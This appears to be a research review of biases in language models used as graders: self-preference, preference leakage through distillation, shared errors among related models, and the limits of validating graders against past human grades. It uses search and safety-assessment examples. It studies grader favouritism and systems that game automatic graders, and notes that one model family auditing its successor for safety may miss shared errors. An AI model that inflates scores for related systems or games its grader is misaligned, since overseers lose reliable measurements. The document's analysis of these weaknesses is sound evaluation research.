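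Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The 8,707 questions also existed in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers a separate measure of each model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

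Across all the models, a grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was grading. Most of that correlation could reflect the models' quality, since the better models were also more similar to the graders. After the researchers controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine graders and was significant for each.

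Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it worse. Still, the result held for similar models in general, not only those from one family, so the usual precaution of excluding the grader's own model from a leaderboard may not be enough.

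### Preference leakage

Training on another model's answers can pass on its style along with its knowledge. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. It involves a data generator, which writes answers to a set of prompts, a student, which trains on those answers, and a grader, which scores the student's later work. Leakage occurs if the student's score is inflated because the grader and the generator are related:

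E[S_J(y | x)] > E[S_J′(y | x)]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the student's answer and E is the average over prompts and answers. S_J is the score from a grader related to the generator. S_J′ is the score from an unrelated grader that is equally good at judging quality. The comparison can still be unfair if one grader is more lenient, because that grader would give every student a higher score. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing students in pairs, since leniency can't help both students in a pair.

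GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as both generators and graders. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. These student models started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that they wouldn't already have picked up another model's style. The graders then compared the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

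If W_own is a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and W_other is its win rate according to the other student's teacher, the preference leakage score for that student simplifies to

(W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other)

The published score averages this over the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, the score is (60 − 40) / (60 + 40), or 20%. The score equals the difference between the two graders' win rates in percentage points when the students are evenly matched, and is larger when the match is lopsided.

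This design controls for quality. If one student were simply better, both graders would give it more wins and the score would stay at zero.

| Graders compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. Gemini may have been unusually partial to its own students, or GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences. In the second case, GPT-4o and Llama would each have favoured the other's student about as much as its own, and the score for that pair would have been near zero even if both were biased against all other models. The score only compares two graders with each other, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

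For the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely each grader was related to the model that wrote the data.

| Relationship between generator and grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator is a student of the grader, trained on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator is a student of the grader, trained on the same prompts | 19.3% |
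| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two middle cases, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a new student, and the original teacher then graded the new student. The extra model barely weakened the bias. An evaluator who checks only whether a system was trained directly on the grader's outputs would miss this bias.

In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4o as the grader, and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker. Weaker graders make more random mistakes, which pull win rates towards 50% and the score towards zero, so the 2.8% may be too low.

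The amount and kind of training also mattered. When the researchers diluted the teacher's answers with human-written text or answers from many other models, the score fell in proportion, and they found no safe threshold. The smallest students generally showed the most leakage, perhaps because they picked up the teacher's format more readily than its substance. Direct preference optimization, in which the student learns from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying the teacher's answers, reduced the average score from 23.6% to 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, without training on them, produced a score of −2.7%.

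Recognition probably wasn't the main cause, since the graders did no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. But a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore had detectable differences, which may still have affected the grades.

A rewriting test gives more direct evidence that style matters. The researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the original wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or formatting, but hardly changed without the original wording. But having a single model rewrite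 all the answers also makes them more alike, which could lower the score by itself.

Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming. A shared idea of good writing also explains this better than a shared gap in knowledge does.

None of this shows which grader was closer to human judgement, so the researchers used existing human votes on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They took the share of the student's losses that GPT-4 scored as wins and subtracted the share of its wins that GPT-4 scored as losses. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in the students' favour. This is a differential bias measured against human judgement, although some of it could come from a general habit, such as favouring long answers, that happened to help the students.

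| Change to GPT-4's grading | Excess errors in the student's favour |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Different prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration, using a separate held-out set | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration, which adjusts scores after grading, helped much. Paraphrasing failed here, and it is hard to explain why, since removing style had reduced leakage in the contests between students.

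The evidence from real leaderboards is much thinner. AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 model as its grader, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It ranked its own grader one place higher. Four models are too few to support the researchers' claim of a substantial real-world effect.

### Do graders recognize their own text?

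Some graders can recognize their own answers, although they can't recognize their students'. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an early controlled test of whether this recognition causes self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized news articles, then judged which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

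The models also preferred their own summaries. Without human grades, such a preference usually proves nothing, since the model's summary may have been better. But the researchers could compare the graders with each other. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, at least one is wrong. For each pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%.

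To test whether this preference is linked to self-recognition, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were over 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of summaries, showed the same linear relationship.

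This training made the models more confident in general when choosing between two texts, and that confidence, rather than recognition, may explain its effect. A model that already leaned slightly towards its own summaries would then score higher on both recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Their label experiment is more direct because the text stayed the same. When the researchers labelled each summary with the wrong writer's name, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary that carried their own name. This happened on only one of the two news datasets, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either. A grader can therefore favour its own name, though evaluators normally hide the writers' names.

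### When a model is right to prefer itself

If a strong model gives the better answer in most comparisons, a fair grader should usually choose it, even when it is grading itself. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the grader. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To separate deserved from undeserved preferences, the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

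On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. The two maths figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is right in 95 of 100 comparisons and the other answer is right in the remaining five. If the model chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five, it chooses its own answer 99 times and is correct in 95 of them, or 96%. Yet it has also chosen its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

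More accurate models were better graders overall, but on the maths and knowledge questions they were also more likely to favour their own wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this bias, especially in models trained to reason at length.

Even with this control, a grader that chooses its own wrong answer may be favouring its own work or may be unable to answer the question, the same ambiguity that affected the results of Krumdick and colleagues. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these two explanations. For each question the grader had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the grader to choose again. They counted as self-preference only the grader's additional support for its own wrong answer compared with the other model's.

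They applied this control to the data and methods of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another model's judgement.

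On the multiple-choice knowledge questions, a substantial preference survived, and in the Qwen2.5 family it grew with size.

| Grader | Average support for its own wrong answer | Excess over support for another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

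The average of 10% combines very different results across models and tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points, while the small Llama-3.2-3B had one of −12.6. On maths, most of the preferences vanished. The researchers also found weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning helps.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the other 90% to the graders' uncertainty on hard questions. That is a good reason not to call it self-preference, but the grader can still favor related models. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad answers to questions it can answer and 40% of bad answers to questions it can't. If 60% of a related model's bad answers are to questions the grader can't answer, compared with 30% of an unrelated model's, the grader will catch 60% of the related model's bad answers and 75% of the unrelated model's.

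The grader's specificity is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% for the relative and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% for the unrelated system. The grader misses a larger share of the relative's bad answers, although it is equally accurate for both systems on equally hard cases.

### Twenty models at matched quality

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied self-preference on open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answers, and tried to reduce it by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the final stages of training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (not the Prophet Arena team) instead compared answers of roughly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points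 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Scores ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking for a separate choice on each of five criteria reduced the bias of the four most self-favouring models by 31.5% on average.

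Greater capability didn't reliably reduce the bias. The published figures for the 20 models give a correlation of only about 0.17 between self-preference and the ability to spot a clearly better answer, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small. The data therefore barely support Tech Times's report that more capable models were often more biased. Roytburg and colleagues found better evidence for that claim in the Qwen2.5 family, where the bias increased with model size, but their result covers only one family and mainly one type of question.

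The measurement also has two problems. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method's classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. Some of the "equal" pairs therefore probably weren't equal.

The other problem is that subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the model chose the same answer in both orders, whatever the model prefers. A model that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The results combine the effects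 of recognition, familiarity and a learned idea of a good answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they also can't separate self-preference from preference for a model's family.

### Which relationships matter most

Only the preference leakage experiments measured several degrees of lineage on one scale. Leakage was greatest for systems trained on the grader's own answers and almost as great for systems that learned from one of its students. It was much smaller for systems trained by another model in the grader's series, and smallest for those trained by a model from a different series in the same family.

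| Relationship | Measured effect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System trained on the grader's answers | Leakage score of 23.6% | Tests with graders newer than 2024 |
| System trained on answers from the grader's student | 19.3% to 22.3% | Tests with longer chains of students |
| System trained on answers from the grader's series | 8.9% | Direct grading of one family member by another |
| System trained on answers from a different series in the grader's family | 2.8% | A grader from another series that is equally capable |
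| Same architecture | Same wrong answer 7.6 points more often | Effect on grades |
| Different companies | Same wrong answer on 40% to 60% of shared misses | A comparison with people who miss the same questions |

The four leakage scores come from one pair of Mistral students and have no confidence intervals, so the order of the first two is uncertain. The drop from about 20% to 9% is large enough to take more seriously.

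The bias of a model grading its own answers can't be placed on this scale because researchers measured it in other ways. After controlling for quality and difficulty, they found effects ranging from a clear preference for the model's own answers to a clear preference against them. The evidence doesn't show that same-model grading is always the most biased arrangement, even though it is the most obvious conflict of interest.

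The evidence is weakest for a case many developers face, in which an existing model grades its successor. The two may share a base model, data and reward signals, even if neither trained on the other's answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) comes closest to testing this case, using graders that handle images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores that one model gave another showed a preference for the related model. If each score were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would show that preference about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. A stronger test would have people grade answers from a grader's successor and from an unrelated system, then compare the grader's specificity on bad answers of similar difficulty from each.

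## Whether agreement with past human grades breaks the circle

Evaluators who cite past human grades against the charge of circularity rely on an argument that they seldom write out. It has three premises.

1. Independence: people graded the old answers without help from the model.
2. Match: the grader gave nearly the same grades to those answers.
3. Similarity: the new system's answers are relevantly similar to the old ones.

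The conclusion is that the evaluator can trust the grader's grades of the new system at least as much as its grades of the old answers. This follows only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets of answers, so that its sensitivity and specificity carry over. The new answers can differ from the old ones in topic or length as long as those rates stay the same.

### What each premise removes

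The independence premise removes self-certification. The match premise makes the human grades a measure of the grader's accuracy. It also removes leakage, provided nobody used the same grades to build or tune the grader.

Together, these premises only partly address shared error. A grader that matched people on the old answers can't have shared many of the old systems' mistakes, except those that people also missed. It may still share the mistakes of a system built after the human grading. The similarity premise rules this out, but there is a specific reason to doubt that premise if the grader and the new system share a training lineage, because related models tend to make the same mistakes and prefer the same style.

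Agreement with human grades therefore breaks the circle in the strict sense. An evaluator who has established independence and match, and who assumes similarity, is extrapolating from old answers to new ones. The extrapolation may be wrong, but the evaluator hasn't assumed the conclusion.

The reasoning becomes circular again if the evaluator uses the grader's own output to support the similarity premise. Suppose the grader passes 95% of a new system's answers, and the evaluator concludes that so few answers are bad that the grader's errors on them hardly matter. That conclusion relies on the grader's own pass rate, which could also be 95% if the grader missed most of the bad answers.

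### The bias in a new system's score

A system's grading bias is the average difference between the grader's grade and the human grade on that system's answers:

b = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − hᵢ)

Here gᵢ is 1 if the grader passes answer *i* and 0 if it fails it, and hᵢ is the human grade on the same scale. For pass/fail grades, b is simply the reported pass rate minus the human one. If humans pass a share *p* of the answers, then

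b = (1 − p)(1 − specificity) − p(1 − sensitivity)

The first term counts bad answers that the grader passes, and the second counts good answers that it fails. For the 1,000 old answers in the running example, b = 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points in the systems' favour.

Agreement does limit the bias on the old answers it was calculated from. Each disagreement can move that bias by only 1/n, so with 90.5% agreement it was at most 9.5 points in either direction.

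No such limit exists for a new system. Two graders could give identical grades to all 1,000 old answers and still differ on the new system's answers. If humans pass 70% of those, a grader that makes errors at its usual rates has a bias of 2.5 points, while one that passes everything has a bias of 30 points. Agreement, κ, sensitivity and specificity on the old answers would be the same for both graders, and a larger sample of old answers wouldn't distinguish them.

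### How the ranking reverses

The evaluator in the running example now grades the two new systems. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, and its specificity is still 0.80 for the rival but only 0.50 for its relative.

| | Human pass rate | Specificity | Reported pass rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 70% | 0.80 | 72.5% | +2.5 points |
| Same-lineage system | 70% | 0.50 | 81.5% | +11.5 points |
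| Rival | 74% | 0.80 | 75.5% | +1.5 points |

The relative's reported rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.815, and the rival's is 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.755. The rival leads by four points under human grades but trails by six under the grader, even though the published agreement is still 90.5%.

Grading more answers doesn't help. With 1,000 answers from each system, the 95% confidence interval for the relative's lead runs from about 2.4 to 9.6 points, so an ordinary significance test would show a significant lead for the wrong system.

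A specificity of 0.50 is a deliberately large drop, but the ranking reverses whenever the grader's specificity on the relative's errors is below 0.70, the point at which the systems tie. This can happen even if the grader doesn't favour its relative. In the earlier illustration, where the grader couldn't answer many of the questions its relative got wrong, its specificity was 60% for the relative and 75% for the unrelated system. Those rates would give the relative a reported score of 78.5% and the unrelated system 76.8%, which is again the wrong order.

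Large differences in quality still show in the grader's results. Even with a specificity of 0.50 for the relative, the rival would come out ahead if its human pass rate were above 82%. Old agreement figures are therefore most dangerous when the contest is close, which is also when evaluators most need a grader.

### Search systems that use the grader's own method

The most direct evidence on what happens when the similarity premise fails comes from search research, because a search system can use the same method as the grader. A re-ranker, the last stage of many search systems, scores passages for relevance just as UMBRELA does, but uses the scores to sort the results.

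*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compared UMBRELA's automatic grades with human ones on 77 entries that 19 teams had submitted to TREC in 2024. The two sets of grades ranked the entries in much the same order, and the study concluded that UMBRELA's could replace the human ones. The queries were new, so the match couldn't have come from memorized grades.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They first checked whether weak entries had made the agreement look better than it was. Kendall's τ was 0.89 for all 75 systems in their analysis, about 0.84 for the best 60, and only 0.51 for the best 20. In the re-sorting experiment from the first section, with UMBRELA as the last step of every system, τ fell further.

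| Systems compared | τ for the original entries | τ after sorting by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

A τ of −0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA ordered seven of the ten pairs the opposite way from the human assessors. This is less striking than it looks because people had graded only 27 queries, and five systems of similar quality can easily change places by chance. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 was also there before the re-sorting.

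Part of the fall in τ may instead have occurred because giving every system the same last step makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any grader to rank. That can't explain the inflated scores, however. For the twelve systems with near-perfect scores from UMBRELA, the bias was more than 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two entries from Clarke's team show the difference between gaming a grader and learning from it. For the first, the team pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. This entry came fifth by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by human grades, even though its prompt was different from UMBRELA's. For the second, the team re-sorted the organisers' baseline results using a model's grades. This produced a real improvement, moving the baseline from ninth to fourth place by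 human grades and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned re-rankers into graders. They tested eight re-rankers from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1) on five years of TREC data. In roughly 40% of cases, the resulting graders agreed with the human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did. In 2022, for example, κ was 0.425 for Rank1-7B and 0.421 for UMBRELA.

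Each grader then scored nine systems: a keyword search engine alone, and the same engine followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The graders tended to give their own re-ranker the highest score and other re-rankers from the same family the next highest. The grader built from RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the grader built from RankLLaMA-13B reversed the two, so at least one of these rankings must be wrong.

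Some of this preference was justified, because the two RankLLaMA re-rankers also had the best average precision (a standard measure of ranking quality) by human grades on the 2019 and 2021 data. But the monoT5 graders also tended to rank their own family first, and the human grades from those years don't support that ranking.

Rank1 is harder to assess. The model graders favoured it, but all three of its versions ranked below every other re-ranker when scored with human grades. However, up to 29% of the passages in its top ten had no human grade, and the researchers think this probably made its human-based scores too low. Past human grades can therefore be unfair to a new system too, if it finds good passages that nobody graded at the time.

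Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that model-based graders significantly favoured search systems built on language models. In a preliminary test, however, they found no evidence that the graders were biased for or against text written by a model.

The same problem can affect systems that write reports. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a grader that checks a report against "nuggets", questions with known answers that a good report should cover. TREC assessors wrote the nuggets for 19 report requests without help from a model. The researchers built a report writer called Crucible, which generates its own nuggets and collects sentences that answer them. They gave some versions of Crucible the grader's prompts, so that it could discard any sentence the grader would reject, and gave another version the assessors' nuggets.

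Near-perfect scores were possible when the prompts or nuggets leaked or a system could predict them. Such prediction is plausible. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible independently came up with one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. But the version with all the nuggets represents a perfect guess, which no real system is likely to achieve. TREC's assessors also hadn't graded Crucible's reports, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain people would have recognized.

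All these experiments test systems that use the grader or something similar to it, which ties them to the grader more closely than a shared base model would. They show that a grader can pass a good check against human grades and then fail on a new kind of system, but not how large the failure is for a chatbot that merely comes from the same developer.

### What the defenders of automatic grades reply

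The defenders' strongest point is that most evaluations compare systems of mixed quality, and the automatic rankings hold up well in those cases, even in Clarke and Dietz's own analysis. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* also tested procedures in which people worked with UMBRELA, and found that these procedures brought the rankings no closer to those from fully human grading. Defenders argue that if people add nothing, there is little reason to pay for them.

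That finding applies to the systems of 2024, few of which used such a grader as a component. It also concerns rankings, but a developer needs to know whether a particular difference between systems is real. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) examined this with TREC data from 2019 to 2023 and found that significance tests on model-generated grades gave a very high rate of false positives. They concluded that models weren't yet ready to replace people as graders.

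Another reply is that human grades aren't an ideal standard either. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft has used model-generated relevance labels at Bing since late 2022. Microsoft chose its prompt by comparing the model's labels with feedback from real searchers, and reported that the model could do substantially better than hired labellers. This is a good argument against treating any human grade as the truth. But Microsoft still regularly compares the model's labels with those of trained assessors, so its practice is closer to checking a grader repeatedly than to certifying it once.

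Meng and colleagues agree with Clarke and Dietz that grading and re-ranking are the same task, and conclude that researchers can avoid a lot of duplicated work by building graders from existing re-rankers. They acknowledge the bias and list reducing it as future work.

### Can a model grade its own system?

In *Can I use the same model* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar say developers can usually use one model both for a product and for grading it, because the grader does a different and narrower task, such as deciding whether an answer meets one criterion. They judge the grader by whether it reaches high sensitivity and specificity on human-graded answers held out from tuning. If it can't, they suggest trying another model, but they don't recommend this by default because adding a provider can take considerable work.

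In the running example, whether this advice works depends on where the held-out answers come from. If they come from the same-lineage system, the developer sees a specificity of 0.50 and knows to look for another grader. Reporting the two rates separately matters because overall agreement on that system's answers would be 81.5%, which many teams would accept. If the answers come from older systems, the developer sees rates of 0.95 and 0.80, approves the grader and gets the ranking wrong. The advice is sound for a team working on its own product, which will often have recent answers to label. It is much weaker as a defence of a public leaderboard that relies on last year's grades.

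Dietz argues nearly the opposite in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*. She says that in most set-ups the grading prompt closely mirrors the prompt that produced the answer, which makes the grader ineffective. A better rubric can't fix this, and the problem is hard to notice because the scores are high and look sound. She proposes having human experts decide which pieces of information an answer must contain, and using the model only to match answers against them.

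The running example supports her point about silence, since nothing in the grader's output distinguishes the misleading 81.5% from an accurate score. But "ineffective" is too strong, because the grader still catches half of the related model's bad answers and would correctly rank a much better competing model. Her remedy fits the evidence well when the grader lacks knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct human-written reference greatly improved grading on questions the grader had got wrong. The Crucible experiments add the condition that developers must not be able to see or predict what the experts wrote.

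Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, also explicitly states the similarity premise and explains why she expects it to fail more often over time. Researchers validate a grader on existing systems, and its good results encourage developers to build it into new ones. The new systems do improve, but they are no longer the kind that researchers used to validate the grader. She concludes that an agreement figure is valid only for the datasets, human grades and class of systems used to calculate it, and that evaluators need fresh human grades in every cycle.

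She thinks precautions such as hidden labels or varied prompts won't solve this, because developers can build those into their systems too. Human graders are different, she argues, because nobody can install their judgement as a reusable component in the same way. Developers can come close by training a model to predict human grades, but that model learns from grades people have already given, and people can still notice something new in the next system.

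### The argument that calibration cannot help

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* goes further than Dietz, arguing that calibrating a grader can't remove the circularity at all. In its central example, an agent asks a second model, packaged as an "expert" tool, whether a task is risky. The agent's software records the reply as an observation, like the result of a database query, and the agent acts on it. The second model hasn't observed anything, so its opinion gains authority only by passing through a tool.

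The paper derives its conclusion from three assumptions: the software treats agent and tool outputs as interchangeable, it accepts any tool's result as an observation, and model-generated text can influence which claims the system asserts. Under these assumptions, a model's claim is supported by another claim of the same kind. The paper presents this as a logical result that needs no experiment, and limits it to software built this way.

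A grader checked against human grades doesn't fit those assumptions well. The paper defines a step as adding support if it brings in new observations, and 1,000 human grades are new observations of how often the grader is right. They support a statistical claim about many verdicts, though they don't turn a single verdict into an observation. The paper doesn't discuss held-out human grades, so it gives no reason why this claim would be circular.

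The argument also can't explain the difference between the two systems in the running example. Both scores come from the same model judging another model, yet the bias is 1.5 points for the rival and 11.5 for the relative. The problem was a false assumption about the relative's errors, and people could have discovered that it was false by grading some of the relative's answers. The paper does describe one real danger, which is that quoting the 90.5% beside the 81.5% makes the new score seem better supported than it is.

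### Thermometers and independent errors

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a philosophical history of the thermometer, describes a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists needed to know the true temperature, but they did not yet have a thermometer they knew was accurate.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. If a type measures temperature correctly, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but differed by several degrees near 300 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities kept agreeing, so Regnault preferred them.

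The history of thermometers is evidence that validation is possible without prior access to the truth. People began with their own sense of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched it, and later used better instruments to correct it. Human grades can likewise be a starting point without being infallible. But the mercury thermometers also show the weakness of the similarity premise, because matching between 0 and 100 °C did not guarantee matching at 300 °C.

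Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one correct, because instruments with the same error also agree. In the running example, if the grader passes an old answer, the chance that the answer is bad is 60/725, or about 8%. If a second grader with the same sensitivity and specificity also passes it, and the two graders' errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second verdict adds no information and the chance stays at 8%.

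Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 raises this problem. The previous model, Opus 4.7, summarized Opus 4.8's training transcripts for review and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 also helped run the automated audits. Agreement among models from one family may reflect shared assumptions, so it is weaker evidence about the new model than the same level of agreement among unrelated graders would be. Outside organizations, including UK AISI, ran some tests of their own, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

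Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and tested whether the grader gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. This test can detect favouritism towards a name, but not errors that the grader shares with the model it grades. It would find nothing in the running example, because the grader passes half of the related model's bad answers however they are labelled.

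## Checks with unrelated graders, panels and answers of known quality

Evaluators who can't afford to have people grade a new system's answers can check a grader more cheaply by using graders from other developers, combining several graders into a panel, or testing the grader on answers that are right or wrong by construction. For a few kinds of judgement, they can also consult records that no grader produced, such as the logs of a coding tool.

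### Graders from another developer

A simple precaution is to stop models from grading their own answers. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Enginuity*, did this when they tested four models on questions about engineering diagrams from US military repair manuals. An expert wrote 60 questions, each with a reference answer and an explanation of why it was right. The grader received the question, reference answer and explanation, and scored a model's answer from 1 to 5.

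In Kumar and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat graded each other's answers. Both also graded answers from Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, whose published scores are averages of the two grades. An expert then scored 15 answers, three for each point on the scale. The weighted κ between the expert and the graders was 0.40, and the Pearson correlation was 0.67. With only 15 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.88. The paper presents these figures as support for its design, but the support is weak. The figures also combine both graders, so we can't tell from them whether one was stricter than the other.

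This matters because the two leading models had different graders. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude scored 3.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 3.00. If *q* is a system's true quality and *s* is a grader's strictness, meaning the points it takes off every answer, then

Claude's score − GPT's score = (q_Claude − q_GPT) + (s_Claude − s_GPT)

If Claude is 0.2 points stricter than GPT-5.2, the two systems are equally good. The rule removes self-grading but mixes the graders' strictness into the comparison. A comparison of GPT-5.2 with Gemma includes half the difference in strictness, because both graders scored Gemma.

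Both graders scored the same 240 answers from Gemma and Qwen. Those scores would have been enough to estimate how much stricter one grader was than the other, but the paper reports only the averages. Kumar and colleagues warn that 60 questions are too few to rank the models by these scores. GPT-5.2 came out ahead, 2.88 to 2.82, when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

Differences in strictness can be much larger than 0.2 points. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 12 school science curriculum units on nine criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Two experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and with the reasoning behind it.

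| Grader | Average score out of 3 | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% |

Gemini's grades are 0.77 points higher than Claude's, about a quarter of the scale. If Gemini graded one developer's unit and Claude graded an equally good unit from another developer, the first would appear far better. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ less.

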